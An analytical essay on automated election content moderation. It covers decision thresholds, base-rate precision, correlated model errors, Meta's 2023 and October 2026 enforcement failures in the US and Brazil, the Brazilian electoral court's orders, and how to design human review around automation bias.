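If a wrongful deletion and a missed violation are equally bad, the company should act above 0.5. A deletion threshold of 0.95, like the one in the Alder County example, makes sense only if a wrongful deletion is 19 times as bad as a missed violation. At 0.99 it would have to be 99 times as bad. Every threshold implies such a ratio, though companies rarely describe their thresholds this way.

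An approaching vote usually raises both costs, because there is less time to put either mistake right. The threshold depends only on the ratio between them, however. If both costs triple, it stays where it was. The invented costs below show how it can move in either direction:

| Decision | Cost of wrongful action | Cost of missed violation | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a post about closing times, a month before | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
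| The same, the evening before | 10 | 30 | 0.25 |
| The same, after polls close | 2 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Suspend a campaign's account as a bot, a month before | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| The same, the evening before | 90 | 10 | 0.90 |

These numbers assume that, on the eve of the vote, leaving up a false closing time does more harm than removing a true one. Someone thinking of the volunteer in Alder County could reverse the 10 and the 30, which would raise the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75. The formula can't settle which weights are right, but people have to state their weights to use it. The table also shows why a single "election mode" that lowers every threshold would be a mistake, since the reasons for removing false voting information quickly don't justify suspending campaigns quickly.

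Higher stakes strengthen the case for human review. Suppose a review carries a loss of r and the reviewer is always right. Review then has the lowest expected loss when p lies between r / c_FN and 1 − r / c_FP. If the loss from each mistake is ten times that of a review, this range runs from 0.10 to 0.90. If both losses from mistakes grow tenfold on the eve of the vote, it runs from 0.01 to 0.99, and far more posts warrant review just when the queues are longest. Real reviewers are slower and make mistakes, so the true range is narrower.

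The rule also requires p to be a real probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. Staff can check this by reviewing 1,000 posts that scored about 0.95, of which about 950 should be violations. A model that passes this check in the spring may fail it in the autumn, when people are posting about different things.

After the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta lowered its thresholds for content from Israel and Gaza under four policies, which the Oversight Board lists as violent and graphic content, hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment. Meta accepted more wrongful removals to miss fewer violations at a time when it had too few reviewers for the surge in posts. It had still not restored the old thresholds by 11 December.

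The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerned an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza. Software removed the video, then rejected the user's appeal because a classifier was highly confident that the video broke the rules. No person reviewed it at either stage. When the Board chose the case, Meta reviewed the video and couldn't tell whether it showed internal organs, which its rule prohibited. Meta added that even if the video did show them, it should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user was raising awareness.

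The Board thought the lower threshold may have contributed to the removal, but if the classifier's confidence score was high, the video might have been removed under the old threshold too. The handling of the appeal looks like the more serious fault, because rejecting an appeal on the basis of a high confidence score gives the user no protection when a high-scoring decision is wrong.

In the Oversight Board case *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, software removed a video of a woman pleading with her kidnappers. Meta had stored a copy in a media-matching bank, and its rule at the time prohibited footage of the moment of a terrorist attack, even when people shared it to condemn the attack. The removal followed this rule, so a more accurate detector would have made the same decision.

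People at Meta changed the rule too slowly. Meta saw that families were sharing such videos to draw attention to the hostages. Around 20 October it began allowing them, but only from accounts in a programme that guarantees extra human review, because Meta was unsure it had enough reviewers for everyone else. It extended the exception to all users on 16 November and announced it publicly on 5 December. The Board concluded that Meta should have moved sooner. A platform could face the same problem in an election if a court changed the voter identification rules a week before the vote and the platform's policy still described the old ones.

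### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the posts it flags if violations are rare. Suppose a system checks 10 million posts, of which 10,000 (0.1%) break a rule. If it catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other posts, it flags 9,000 posts correctly and 49,950 wrongly. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that break a rule, is about 15%.

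Nothing has malfunctioned. There are 999 harmless posts for every violation, so a small error rate on harmless posts produces far more mistakes than the system can match with correct removals. Changing either the share of violations or the error rate on harmless posts changes the result dramatically:

| Posts that break a rule | Harmless posts wrongly flagged | Correct actions | Wrongful actions | Precision |
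|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 90,000 | 49,500 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9,000 | 49,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 9,000 | 4,995 | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 900 | 49,995 | 2% |

If 0.1% of posts break a rule, the system can reach 95% precision only if it wrongly flags no more than about one harmless post in 21,000. Meta's reported precision of above 90% on Facebook suggests that its systems make far fewer mistakes on harmless posts than this hypothetical one, or that much of what they remove is common and easy to recognise, unlike false claims about voting in one county.

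Acting on every flag in the 15% example catches 9,000 violations but causes 49,950 wrongful actions. This is better than doing nothing only if a missed violation is more than 5.5 times as bad as a wrongful action. That may well be true if the action is adding a label that links to the official election site, but it almost certainly isn't if the action is suspending an account.

Because violations are rare, a model can also do well in a test but poorly on a live platform. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) scored models separately on posts drawn at random and on posts that moderators had acted on. It used F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. One model, gemma4, scored 92 on the moderated posts with the full policy in its prompt, but 52 on the random ones. Companies that announce test results should therefore say what share of the test posts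 broke a rule.

### When mistakes strike together

An average error rate also doesn't show how mistakes are distributed. Suppose 100 campaigns each publish 1,000 lawful posts in the final week. Human reviewers wrongly remove 5% of them, and their mistakes are independent, so each campaign loses about 50 posts and hardly any loses more than 80. A model then replaces the reviewers and wrongly removes only 2%, but that 2% is every post from two campaigns, because each post contained a slogan that the model misclassified as a call to violence.

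The reviewers made 5,000 mistakes and the model made 2,000, so the company could truthfully announce a 60% reduction. But the model's mistakes left two campaigns unable to reach voters in the week before the vote, while every campaign could still reach them under the reviewers. The model's errors were correlated, and such errors are the main reason Meta's claim of 13% fewer mistakes can't show that an election is safer under the new system. Human reviewers can also make correlated errors, for example if they all follow the same faulty guideline.

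Adding more copies of the model does little to help. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested this with forecasting questions. Ten copies of one model tended to be right and wrong on the same questions, with an average correlation of about 0.68 between their errors. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that N correlated ones are worth:

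N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the correlation. With N = 10 and ρ = 0.68, the answer is about 1.4. The ten copies together were right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% that one copy managed alone. Forecasting is a different task from moderation, but in both a group of judges corrects mistakes only when its members make different ones.

Using models from different companies may help less than hoped. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. This measure doesn't carry over directly to moderation,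 because a choice between removing and keeping a post has only one wrong answer. The relevant measure for moderation is how often two models fail on the same posts.

Kim and colleagues also found that when they used one model to grade the others, it overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. Meta's plan to use AI to help measure prevalence carries the same risk. The researchers recommend calibrating such grades against answers known to be right, which for moderation means decisions that people have judged independently.

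Researchers disagree about how to measure whether models share mistakes. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that whether models seem to agree too much depends on how much agreement we expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we include. Two good models should agree about an obvious scam, so a high overall agreement rate reveals very little about whether they make the same mistakes on disputed political posts. A platform needs to check those posts separately.

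### How one mistake spreads

Correlated errors can begin with a single person. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that reworked the national police crest to show three officers beating someone on the ground. A human reviewer later mistakenly added the image to a Meta bank for criminal organisations. In January 2022, software matched the user's post to the bank and deleted it, repeating the reviewer's mistake as it did with every copy it found. Meta told the Oversight Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image entered this kind of bank, which suggests that the check failed or that both reviewers made the same mistake.

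Of the users whose posts of the cartoon were removed, 215 appealed and 210 (98%) succeeded. Meta later reversed all the remaining removals, so the five failed appeals were mistakes too. The user whose case reached the Board was apparently one of those five. Meta had rejected that user's appeal under a different rule, on violence and incitement, and later accepted that this was also wrong.

The successful appeals restored individual posts but left the image in the bank, where it could go on removing others. The appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers at around the time the user lost the post, but the image was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. A month is longer than many official election campaigns. Meta also refused to let the Board publish the total number of removals, so 215 counts only the people who complained.

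A mistaken removal can also affect the user's account, because a removal may bring a strike and enough strikes can restrict or suspend the account. If the "polls close at 7" graphic were in a bank, an Alder County volunteer who had shared it in five groups could collect five strikes for one true statement and be unable to post anything else before the vote. In the Colombian case, Meta had to reverse strikes and feature limits as well as removals. During the Israel-Hamas conflict, it withheld strikes for removals that came from certain banks to limit this harm. A platform could do the same in the last weeks of a campaign, though people who deliberately spread false voting information would also escape strikes.

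Retraining can make the mistake harder to undo. If a company trains its next classifier on posts it has removed, wrongful removals that nobody appealed will be in the data as examples of violations. A classifier trained on the Colombian cartoon could learn to flag other drawings of police officers with batons, including ones that are not in any bank. Deleting the cartoon from the bank would not stop the classifier from flagging those drawings. The Board did not report that this happened with the cartoon, but it is a risk whenever a company treats its past decisions as correct.

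In its June 2023 update, Meta described several changes it had made to its banks in response to the Board. When staff find a lawful image in a bank, they move it to an "ignore" bank so that software leaves future copies up. Some teams had an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement on a group of matching items after a small number of successful appeals, and Meta expected more teams to adopt it. For some established banks, staff identify entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours and consider them for another review. That would usually be fast enough, but a bad entry that starts triggering removals on the Sunday before a Tuesday election could stay active until the polls close. The circuit breaker can pause enforcement sooner, but only after several users have noticed the removal, appealed and won.

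## How errors were caught and undone in the October 2026 campaigns

In October 2026 Meta was enforcing its rules during two large election campaigns. Americans were voting early in midterms that ended on 3 November, and Brazilians were awaiting a 25 October runoff between President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, a son of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Meta admitted mistakes in both countries. A reviewer could have prevented some of them, but others were software faults that involved no decision about anyone's content.

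### The No Kings suspension

On Saturday 17 October, Meta's software took the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, which organises protests against President Trump, offline while its supporters were holding events to encourage early voting, nearly 3,000 by its own count. Andy Stone, Meta's vice-president of communications, said that day that unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting had triggered the company's automated systems, according to The Straits Times. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours and had livestreamed to thousands of people, according to The New Republic's *Meta Defends Blocking No Kings’ Instagram in the Middle of Event*.

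On Sunday Stone gave a different cause. Engineers had found that the spike was mainly in the account's reading activity. A tool using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had been looking up profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, in bursts that resembled bot traffic.

The coalition's objection doesn't apply to the new explanation, because an account can read thousands of pages without posting anything. But IBTimes UK's *Meta Blames Claude AI for No Kings Instagram Ban* points out that Meta did not identify the tool, who was running it or why the company had linked it to the coalition's account. The right fix depends on these details. If the organisers were running the tool, the software was right to detect automation and the penalty was the mistake, but if somebody else was running it, the software blamed the wrong account. A fourfold increase is also weak evidence of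 an attack, since a protest group would probably look up far more posts than usual on the day of its protests.

Stone said that Meta's software also reversed the decision, when an automated re-review about an hour later found that the removal was a mistake and restored the account. The coalition put the outage at about 90 minutes. Its administrators regained full access only at 5:33 p.m. New York time, a delay Stone attributed to problems with their access. Until then, followers could see the restored page, but the organisers could not use it to communicate with them. Measuring repair time from the public page alone would therefore make the failure look much shorter than it was for the organisers.

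Stone did not say what prompted the re-review or what information Meta used in it. The No Kings re-review overturned the original decision, unlike the automated appeal review in the Al-Shifa case, so it presumably used different information or a different test. If Meta already had that information when it suspended the account, it could have used it an hour earlier.

A reviewer on duty could probably have prevented this suspension, but only by seeing more than the traffic data. Given only the rapid, sequential requests, the reviewer might well have suspended the account too. Seeing the account's name and knowing about the day's protests would have given the reviewer good reason to hold off, or to limit the account's request rate while leaving the page up.

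According to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, the Oversight Board said the coalition's accounts should have been in cross-check, Meta's programme of extra review for selected accounts. The Board said this would probably have prevented the error. Cross-check would work only if the security system checks the list before it acts. The programme also protects only accounts that someone at Meta has thought to include. A national coalition with a protest scheduled is an obvious candidate, but the volunteer in Alder County would never be on the list.

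On Monday the organisers said Meta's explanation "still doesn't add up" and that people had reported trouble finding No Kings and early-voting content across Meta's platforms, according to The Straits Times' *Meta apologises for ‘No Kings’ Instagram blackout as organisers demand answers*. They asked for accountability and concrete safeguards. Meta's explanation covers one account and would not explain a wider restriction, but user reports can't establish that there was one, because posts can be hard to find for many reasons. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, called for an investigation, which could at least obtain Meta's records of what its software did to the hashtag that day.

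### Lula's advertising account and the Ads Manager fault

Lula's coalition put a much longer list of complaints to Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, known as the TSE. Four of them are easy to run together, although they had different causes:

| When | What went wrong | Was it an enforcement decision? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September | Meta disabled the Lula campaign's ad account | Yes, a wrongful action |
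| 9–10 October | Advertisers could not turn existing Instagram posts into ads | No, a faulty code update |
| 14 October | Meta AI made posters for Bolsonaro but refused to make them for Lula | Yes, a missed violation |
| Reported in October | Lula's profile was missing from searches while Meta recommended Bolsonaro's | Unknown |

The first case began when Meta mistook one of the Lula campaign's own ads for an impersonation of him. Meta disabled the campaign's entire advertising account and admitted the error in October, according to TNOnline's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisões de isonomia* (2026). In March, Meta had publicized its success against fake celebrities. A system made more sensitive to impersonations of a famous person will also tend to flag the real person more often, unless it can check who is behind the account.

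A reviewer could have prevented this mistake more easily than any of the others in Brazil. Meta's authorisation process for political advertisers should have let the reviewer look up who owned the account. A reviewer who was still unsure about the ad could have rejected it and left the campaign's other ads running. The Oversight Board thought Meta should have sent the case to specialist reviewers, according to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026).

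In the second incident, on 9 October, the Lula campaign found that it could not pay to promote its Instagram posts. The problem lasted almost 24 hours. Jornal do Commercio's *Meta admite falhas na campanha de Lula, mas nega interferência nas eleições* (2026) quotes a statement in which Meta said that a code update had broken part of Ads Manager, the tool that advertisers use to buy and run ads. Thousands of advertisers in several countries could not create ads from posts they had already published. They could still upload new ads directly, and ads already running continued. Meta fixed the fault by reversing the update in the early hours of 10 October.

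No content reviewer could have prevented this, because the software had not judged any ad or account. Engineers might have caught it by testing the update more thoroughly or by releasing it to a few advertisers first. A person on duty could have reduced the damage by immediately telling both campaigns that direct uploads still worked. Meta (2026) had said its Election Operations Center, which includes engineers and operations staff, would monitor its platforms in real time during Brazil's presidential election. Either the centre did not learn of the fault quickly or it could not get the update reversed for most of a day.

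Meta's account of a worldwide fault is plausible and would be easy to check against the company's records. If the fault was worldwide, any attempt by Bolsonaro's campaign to create ads from existing posts during those hours should also have failed.

### The gap in Meta AI's name filter

The third incident involved Meta AI, a chatbot that Brazilians can use inside WhatsApp. Brazilians vote by typing their candidate's number into the voting machine. Lula's number was 13 and Flávio Bolsonaro's was 22. In tests, Meta AI refused to make a flag with Lula's name and 13 but made a similar one with the name Flávio and 22, according to Jovem Pan's *TSE dá 24 horas para Meta comprovar igualdade entre campanhas*.

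Meta said the cause was a filter that looked for the candidates' names. According to Exame (2026), the filter recognised "Lula", "Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva", "Bolsonaro" and "Flávio Bolsonaro", but did not always recognise an ordinary first name next to a candidate's number. A request for "Flávio" and 22 could therefore get through. Meta said that a request for "Luiz" and 13 could too, so the gap affected both candidates.

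The rule may have been the same for both candidates, but it probably affected them very unequally. Almost everyone calls the president "Lula", which was on the list, and few people who want a poster of him would ask for "Luiz". Flávio shares his father's surname, so his first name is a natural way to refer to him, and an ordinary request for a poster of him was much more likely to get through the gap. This could have happened without anyone at Meta favouring either candidate.

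Of the two responses, the Flávio flag was the error, a violation that the filter missed. Brazilian rules forbid AI systems to favour or disfavour a candidate, even when a user asks, and Meta said it had temporarily blocked images of all the candidates, so the refusal to draw a Lula flag was what it intended. Meta repaired the filter by also blocking requests that combined a candidate's first name and number, as Folha de Pernambuco's *TSE tem maioria para ordenar que Meta garanta isonomia a candidatos* reports, and said that it had closed the gap on the day it came to light. It did not block "Flávio" and "Luiz" by themselves because that would have stopped many requests unrelated to politics. Adding the number was a sensible way to catch more violations without losing much precision.

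People could not have approved every image request on WhatsApp in advance. But a tester who knew Brazil could have found the problem before the campaign, in minutes, by trying the same requests for each candidate with the names and numbers Brazilians use. Meta had been cutting its moderation staff that year, though nothing published shows that the cuts caused this gap.

### Search results, recommendations and view counts

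The evidence is weaker for the fourth complaint. On 16 October the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo reported on internal messages in which Meta employees discussed problems affecting Lula's campaign and how long they were taking to fix. Exame's summary says Bolsonaro's profile reportedly appeared as a recommendation in some searches, while Lula's did not appear even when someone typed its exact name. The messages showed the employees' concern about the faults, but Folha stressed that the messages contained no admission of election interference.

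Brazil's election rules require platforms to keep candidates' registered profiles out of recommendations unless the campaign has paid for promotion. If the reports are accurate, Meta failed to apply this rule to Bolsonaro's profile. Hiding Lula's profile from people searching for it would be a different mistake, because a profile can be left out of recommendations and still appear in search. Meta denied that its systems classify or distribute content by political ideology. It blamed Brazil's "rigid rules" for excessive enforcement, according to Correio Braziliense's *TSE forma maioria para que Meta não interfira nas eleições brasileiras* (2026). Excessive enforcement could explain a profile missing from search, but not a prohibited recommendation.

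A separate fault made the dispute harder to judge, because people outside Meta could not tell undercounted views from a real loss of reach. Lula's coalition had pointed to an Instagram video from 7 October that showed more likes than views. Meta later admitted that a technical fault had reduced view counts, but said that the fault was worldwide and did not affect particular profiles more than others. Lula's allies said that it mainly affected left-wing users.

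Outside measurements did not settle the matter. Sleeping Giants Brasil, a campaign group, studied 300 Instagram videos from 30 profiles and found unusual results for Nikolas Ferreira, a congressman allied with Bolsonaro. It acknowledged that the comparison did not prove that the algorithm had favoured him. Meta told the court that Lula's Instagram accounts had reached about 1.5 times as many people as Bolsonaro's between 16 August and 25 October. This doesn't prove equal treatment either, because a fault could still have reduced Lula's reach, and a ten-week total could easily hide a few days of low reach in October.

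A person on duty could have searched for both candidates every morning from a new account and noticed a missing profile. They would have needed Meta's internal records to work out why it was missing and how many voters had failed to find it.

### Complaints from Bolsonaro's campaign

Bolsonaro's campaign also complained, mainly about missed violations. On 16 October it asked to join the case at the TSE, accusing Meta of failing to act on paid ads attacking him. It wanted Meta to stop such ads against either candidate. The next day it alleged that Lula was running a "negative propaganda offensive" with Meta's approval, according to The Straits Times' *Meta has 24 hours to prove equal treatment of Lula, Bolsonaro*. If the ads broke a rule and Meta had enough reviewers, they could have handled these ads individually. A negative ad is not necessarily unlawful, so the complaint alone does not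 show how many violations Meta missed.

Lula's lawyer, Ângelo Longo Ferraro, argued that the errors had all favoured Bolsonaro and that repeated errors in one direction amount to a pattern. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because four unrelated faults, each equally likely to hurt either candidate, would all hurt the same one an eighth of the time. The list of faults also came from Lula's campaign, which was looking for them, and Bolsonaro's campaign had its own list. Ferraro also argued that Meta should be liable for failing to correct a bias in its systems even if the bias was unintentional. The name filter is a good example of how such a bias can arise.

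### The court's order of 15 October

Marco Aurélio Bellizze, the judge in charge of the case, issued an interim order on 15 October, ten days before the runoff, and the full court upheld it unanimously the next day. He said there was not yet enough evidence to conclude that Meta had interfered deliberately. The order was preventive and did not punish Meta for earlier faults. It applied to both campaigns until the end of the runoff.

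The order mainly required Meta to apply the same criteria to both candidates. Meta could not treat them unequally when reducing the reach of political posts, restricting search results or withdrawing content from recommendations. It could still enforce election rules, court orders and published policies that it applied identically to both sides. Meta AI had to use the same criteria when accepting or refusing requests about either candidate, and could not produce campaign material for or against them. Bellizze wrote in the order that it did not guarantee reach to any candidate.

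The most specific rule on human oversight concerned advertising. According to Correio Braziliense's *TSE proíbe Meta de limitar alcance de Lula e Flávio* (2026), Meta could not block the campaigns' ad accounts or restrict their sponsored posts without human review. If an automated system imposed a restriction, the company had two hours to reassess it and give the court its reasons. In Exame's account, Meta could either have a person review the restriction or reassess an automatic block within two hours.

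If the rule had applied in September, it might have prevented the loss of Lula's ad account or shortened it to two hours. It would not have helped with the Ads Manager fault, because there was no restriction to review. Bellizze was concerned about restrictions on people outside the official campaigns, and the requirement of equal distribution covered political posts about both candidates. But a volunteer whose own account Meta had suspended had no right to a two-hour review.

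The order also addressed missed violations. The Instituto Democracia em Xeque, a Brazilian research group, had identified 255 profiles that it suspected of belonging to a network producing AI-generated posts. Meta had 24 hours to investigate them and 48 hours to check whether 1,204 posts carried the required labels for AI-generated content. Under such short deadlines, Meta could easily have treated enthusiastic volunteers as a network of fake accounts. But the court asked it to investigate the profiles rather than remove them all, which gave someone a chance to distinguish volunteers from fake accounts.

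Meta also had to deliver, by 21 October, any advertising that Lula's campaign had bought but not received. However, the first round of voting had already taken place, so any ads missing since September could help Lula only in the runoff.

### The Oversight Board and the data-protection inquiry

On 20 October the Oversight Board (2026) published a statement from its co-chairs about both campaigns. They described "recurrent enforcement failures", according to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation*. Some suppressed political speech and others left harmful content in place. The co-chairs said it was unclear why Meta's election work had not led to "a much quicker resolution". They also criticised the lack of published figures on how effective that work was.

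The statement did not bind Meta the way the Board's decisions on individual posts do, and it did not explain what had caused any of the failures. Its most useful criticism concerns the missing figures. Without knowing how many errors Meta's Election Operations Center catches, or how quickly, nobody outside the company can tell whether October was an exception.

Brazil's data-protection authority, the ANPD, opened its own inquiry after federal prosecutors, civil-society groups and members of the public complained of wrongful blocks, notices without specific reasons and undisclosed loss of reach. Estado de Minas' *TSE aperta cerco sobre atuação da Meta na reta final da eleição* reports that the ANPD gave Meta five working days to explain how it suspends accounts, removes posts and limits reach, and how users can obtain human review or appeal. These questions cover ordinary users, whom the two-hour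 rule left out. But the inquiry began in the last days of the campaign, so it was better suited to exposing a general practice than to restoring a particular account before the vote.

### What happened after the runoff

Accounts of the fine differ mainly because it changed during the campaign. Bellizze first set it at R$500,000 a day. In an order signed on 18 October, he gave Meta 24 hours to prove that it was complying, and Jovem Pan reported that the fine could rise to R$1 million if Meta failed to do so. Gazeta News' *TSE dá 24 horas para Meta dar informações sobre igualdade de campanhas* (2026) reported that he had already raised it on 19 October, as did the news agency AFP, which gave the amounts as US$100,000 and US$200,000. The final calculation resolves the conflict. As Tarde's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens eleitorais* (2026) explains, the court charged R$500,000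 a day for the three days from 17 to 19 October and R$1 million a day for the six days from 20 to 25 October, a total of R$7.5 million, or about US$1.5 million at AFP's rate.

Meta had told the court on 19 October that it was complying, and that the later deadlines it had proposed reflected the time its engineers needed, not resistance to the order, according to Jovem Pan's *TSE fixa multa de R$ 7,5 milhões à Meta por descumprir ordens*. Bellizze had already rejected this reasoning, saying that replacing the court's deadlines with Meta's own amounted to disobedience, particularly in a case whose usefulness depended on time.

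Lula won the runoff. On 10 November the court's seven judges unanimously imposed the fine, after electoral prosecutors had also asked for one. Último Segundo's *TSE condena Meta a pagar R$ 7,5 milhões por falhas eleitorais* (2026) counts 17 obligations in the October order, some of which Meta had met late. Meta had also sent documents in fragments, with generic answers and some material in a foreign language. Bellizze refused the Lula campaign's request to raise the fine to R$10 million a day, because the fine was meant to make Meta comply during the campaign, which was over. Paying it then was also too late to repair anything that had gone wrong before the vote.

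The court again found no proof that Meta had deliberately favoured either candidate, but it did not find that Meta had acted neutrally. Bellizze said this type of case did not allow experts to examine the algorithms, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens judiciais*. Proving intent would require a different proceeding with much stronger evidence. Meta's lawyer said the company had obeyed every order and that the only problems were technical faults, which it had quickly corrected. Another judge, André Mendonça, said he had sensed some resistance from the company during the campaign, according to Último Segundo's *TSE decide multar Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão* (2026). Meta did not say whether it would appeal.

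The judges found that Meta had only partly complied with the requirement for human review of restrictions on ad accounts. It had promised to document its process and follow it until 25 October, but it did not tell the court before the runoff ended whether its software had imposed any other restrictions in that period. The court therefore could not tell whether reviewers had checked every restriction, missed some or had nothing to check. Bellizze said it was also impossible to verify the reasons Meta gave for its faults, or how long it took to correct them, because only Meta had the data.

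The court allowed Lula's coalition to read most of what Meta had submitted, but withheld descriptions of Meta AI's filters and the settings for detecting AI-generated content as trade secrets. Researchers can still give the chatbot matching requests about two candidates and compare the answers, but they cannot inspect the list of blocked names to see which other candidates the chatbot would treat unequally.

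## Human review before an intervention takes effect

In October 2026, Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to involve people before restricting the ad accounts of two presidential campaigns. A handful of employees could do that, but giving the same protection to everyone who posts about an election would take far more people than any platform employs. Most of the design work is therefore in choosing which cases people review.

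### How many reviewers it would take

The hypothetical system described earlier checked 10 million posts and flagged 58,950 of them, 9,000 correctly and 49,950 wrongly. If a reviewer spends one minute on each flag, reviewing them all takes about 983 hours. If each reviewer works six hours a day, the platform needs about 164 reviewers to finish in one day.

A large company could afford that for one rule in one language, but a minute is rarely enough for a reviewer to find out when polls close in Alder County. At five minutes per flag, the same batch needs 819 reviewers, and they must all be trained before the surge begins.

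Even then, no reviewer would see the 1,000 violations the software missed. Reading all 10 million posts at one minute each would take nearly 28,000 reviewers.

Suppose the platform instead sends people only the tenth of flagged posts with the widest reach, and that the software is right equally often in every group. Seventeen reviewers can now do the work in a day. The result depends heavily on what the software does with the other 53,055 posts:

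| | Reviewers | Wrongful actions | Flagged violations left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review every flag | 164 | 0 | 0 |
| People review a tenth, software acts on the rest | 17 | 44,955 | 0 |
| People review a tenth, the rest stay up | 17 | 0 | 8,100 |

A few posts usually get most of the views, so those 17 reviewers might protect most readers. But most of the 44,955 people who wrongly lost a post would have small audiences, like the volunteer in Alder County.

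X has measured a similar trade-off in Community Notes, its system in which volunteers write and rate corrections to posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter et al., 2026) describes a filter that X's team built to predict which posts are worth correcting. Over four weeks in June 2026, the filter passed 17.1% of the roughly 683,000 posts in the largest feed. The feed's share of all posts on which X displayed a human-written note fell from 73.4% before filtering to 55.8% after, so the filter lost about a quarter of the relevant posts.

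Some of this loss is deliberate. The filter drops low-visibility posts because too few volunteers would see a note to rate it. A false claim about one county's polling places could easily be among the dropped posts. Neither percentage includes false posts that no volunteer successfully corrected.

### Choosing which cases people see

If human reviewers see only the cases where the model is uncertain, they miss its high-confidence errors, such as the Alder County post that it scored 0.97. A platform can reduce this risk by also sending reviewers all posts on certain subjects, including when, where or how to vote, whatever their scores.

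Reach matters too, but current reach is a poor guide for a post uploaded ten minutes ago, so the system has to predict how far it will spread. Severity can mean either the harm a post could do or the harm of the penalty. A mild violation may still deserve human review if the software proposes to suspend a candidate's account for it. Meta has said that the ranking system in cross-check, its programme of extra review, takes into account the sensitivity of the topic, the severity of the penalty, the chance of a wrongful action, the predicted reach and the type of account.

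That list does not include deadlines. A reviewer might come on duty alone at 5 p.m. on election day with 300 insulting memes in the queue, each shared thousands of times, and one post about a 7 p.m. poll closing time, shared 40 times. At five minutes a case, a reviewer working through a queue sorted by reach would get to the closing-time post after 25 hours. Reviewing that post first would delay each meme by only five minutes. The system should therefore record when a decision will stop being useful and sort the queue partly by that time.

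The type of account can determine who reviews a case and how soon. A reviewer with a list of official campaign accounts can dismiss an impersonation flag in seconds. For a post about local voting hours, the best reviewer is someone who can call the county.

### Holding a post while someone decides

Until a reviewer reaches a case, the post is either up or down, and either may be wrong. In the meantime, the platform can use a holding measure, which is milder than removal and can be undone, such as no longer recommending the post, switching off resharing, or delaying an ad.

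Suppose a post would reach another 1,000 people at a steady rate over the 20 hours before polls close. A hold that cuts its reach by 80% for two hours would keep 80 people from seeing it, which helps if the post is false and does harm if it is true. But if no reviewer opens the case before then, the hold would keep 800 people from seeing it, which is close to deleting the post. A hold therefore needs an expiry time, and staff must decide in advance whether the post returns to normal reach when the hold expires.

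Even a temporary restriction can limit a story's reach in the last weeks of a campaign, and lifting it later doesn't restore the lost time. In October 2020, less than three weeks before the US presidential election, Facebook reduced the distribution of a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop while it waited for fact-checkers. In an August 2024 letter to the House Judiciary Committee, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company should not have demoted the story, and that it no longer demotes posts in the United States while waiting for a fact-check.

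Since authors may not notice lost reach, the platform should also tell them that a review is under way and when it will end.

### Whether reviewers correct the machine

Experiments in other fields suggest that a reviewer who opens a case may not notice when the software is wrong. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from about 82% to 46%.

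If reviewers approved even half of the hypothetical system's wrong flags, the platform would employ 164 people and still make 24,975 wrongful removals. The bias toward agreeing with the software might be weaker in this case, because a reviewer who rejects five of every six flags soon learns to distrust it. People are more likely to defer to a system that is right 19 times out of 20, so improving the classifier can make its remaining errors harder to catch.

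One remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who first recorded a provisional judgement agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't take longer over the task. Deciding first therefore improves accuracy only where people's own judgement is good.

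If a moderation queue contains only posts that software flagged, reviewers know the software's verdict even when its score is hidden. They would also have to review some unflagged posts, without knowing which were which, and that adds to the workload.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues found that people were better at moving away from a model's wrong prediction when they had longer to decide. They suggest giving people more time on cases where the model is unsure. A platform that sets the same one-minute target for every case gives reviewers no extra time on the uncertain ones, which is a particular problem on the night before a vote.

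*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, as moderation does. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either.

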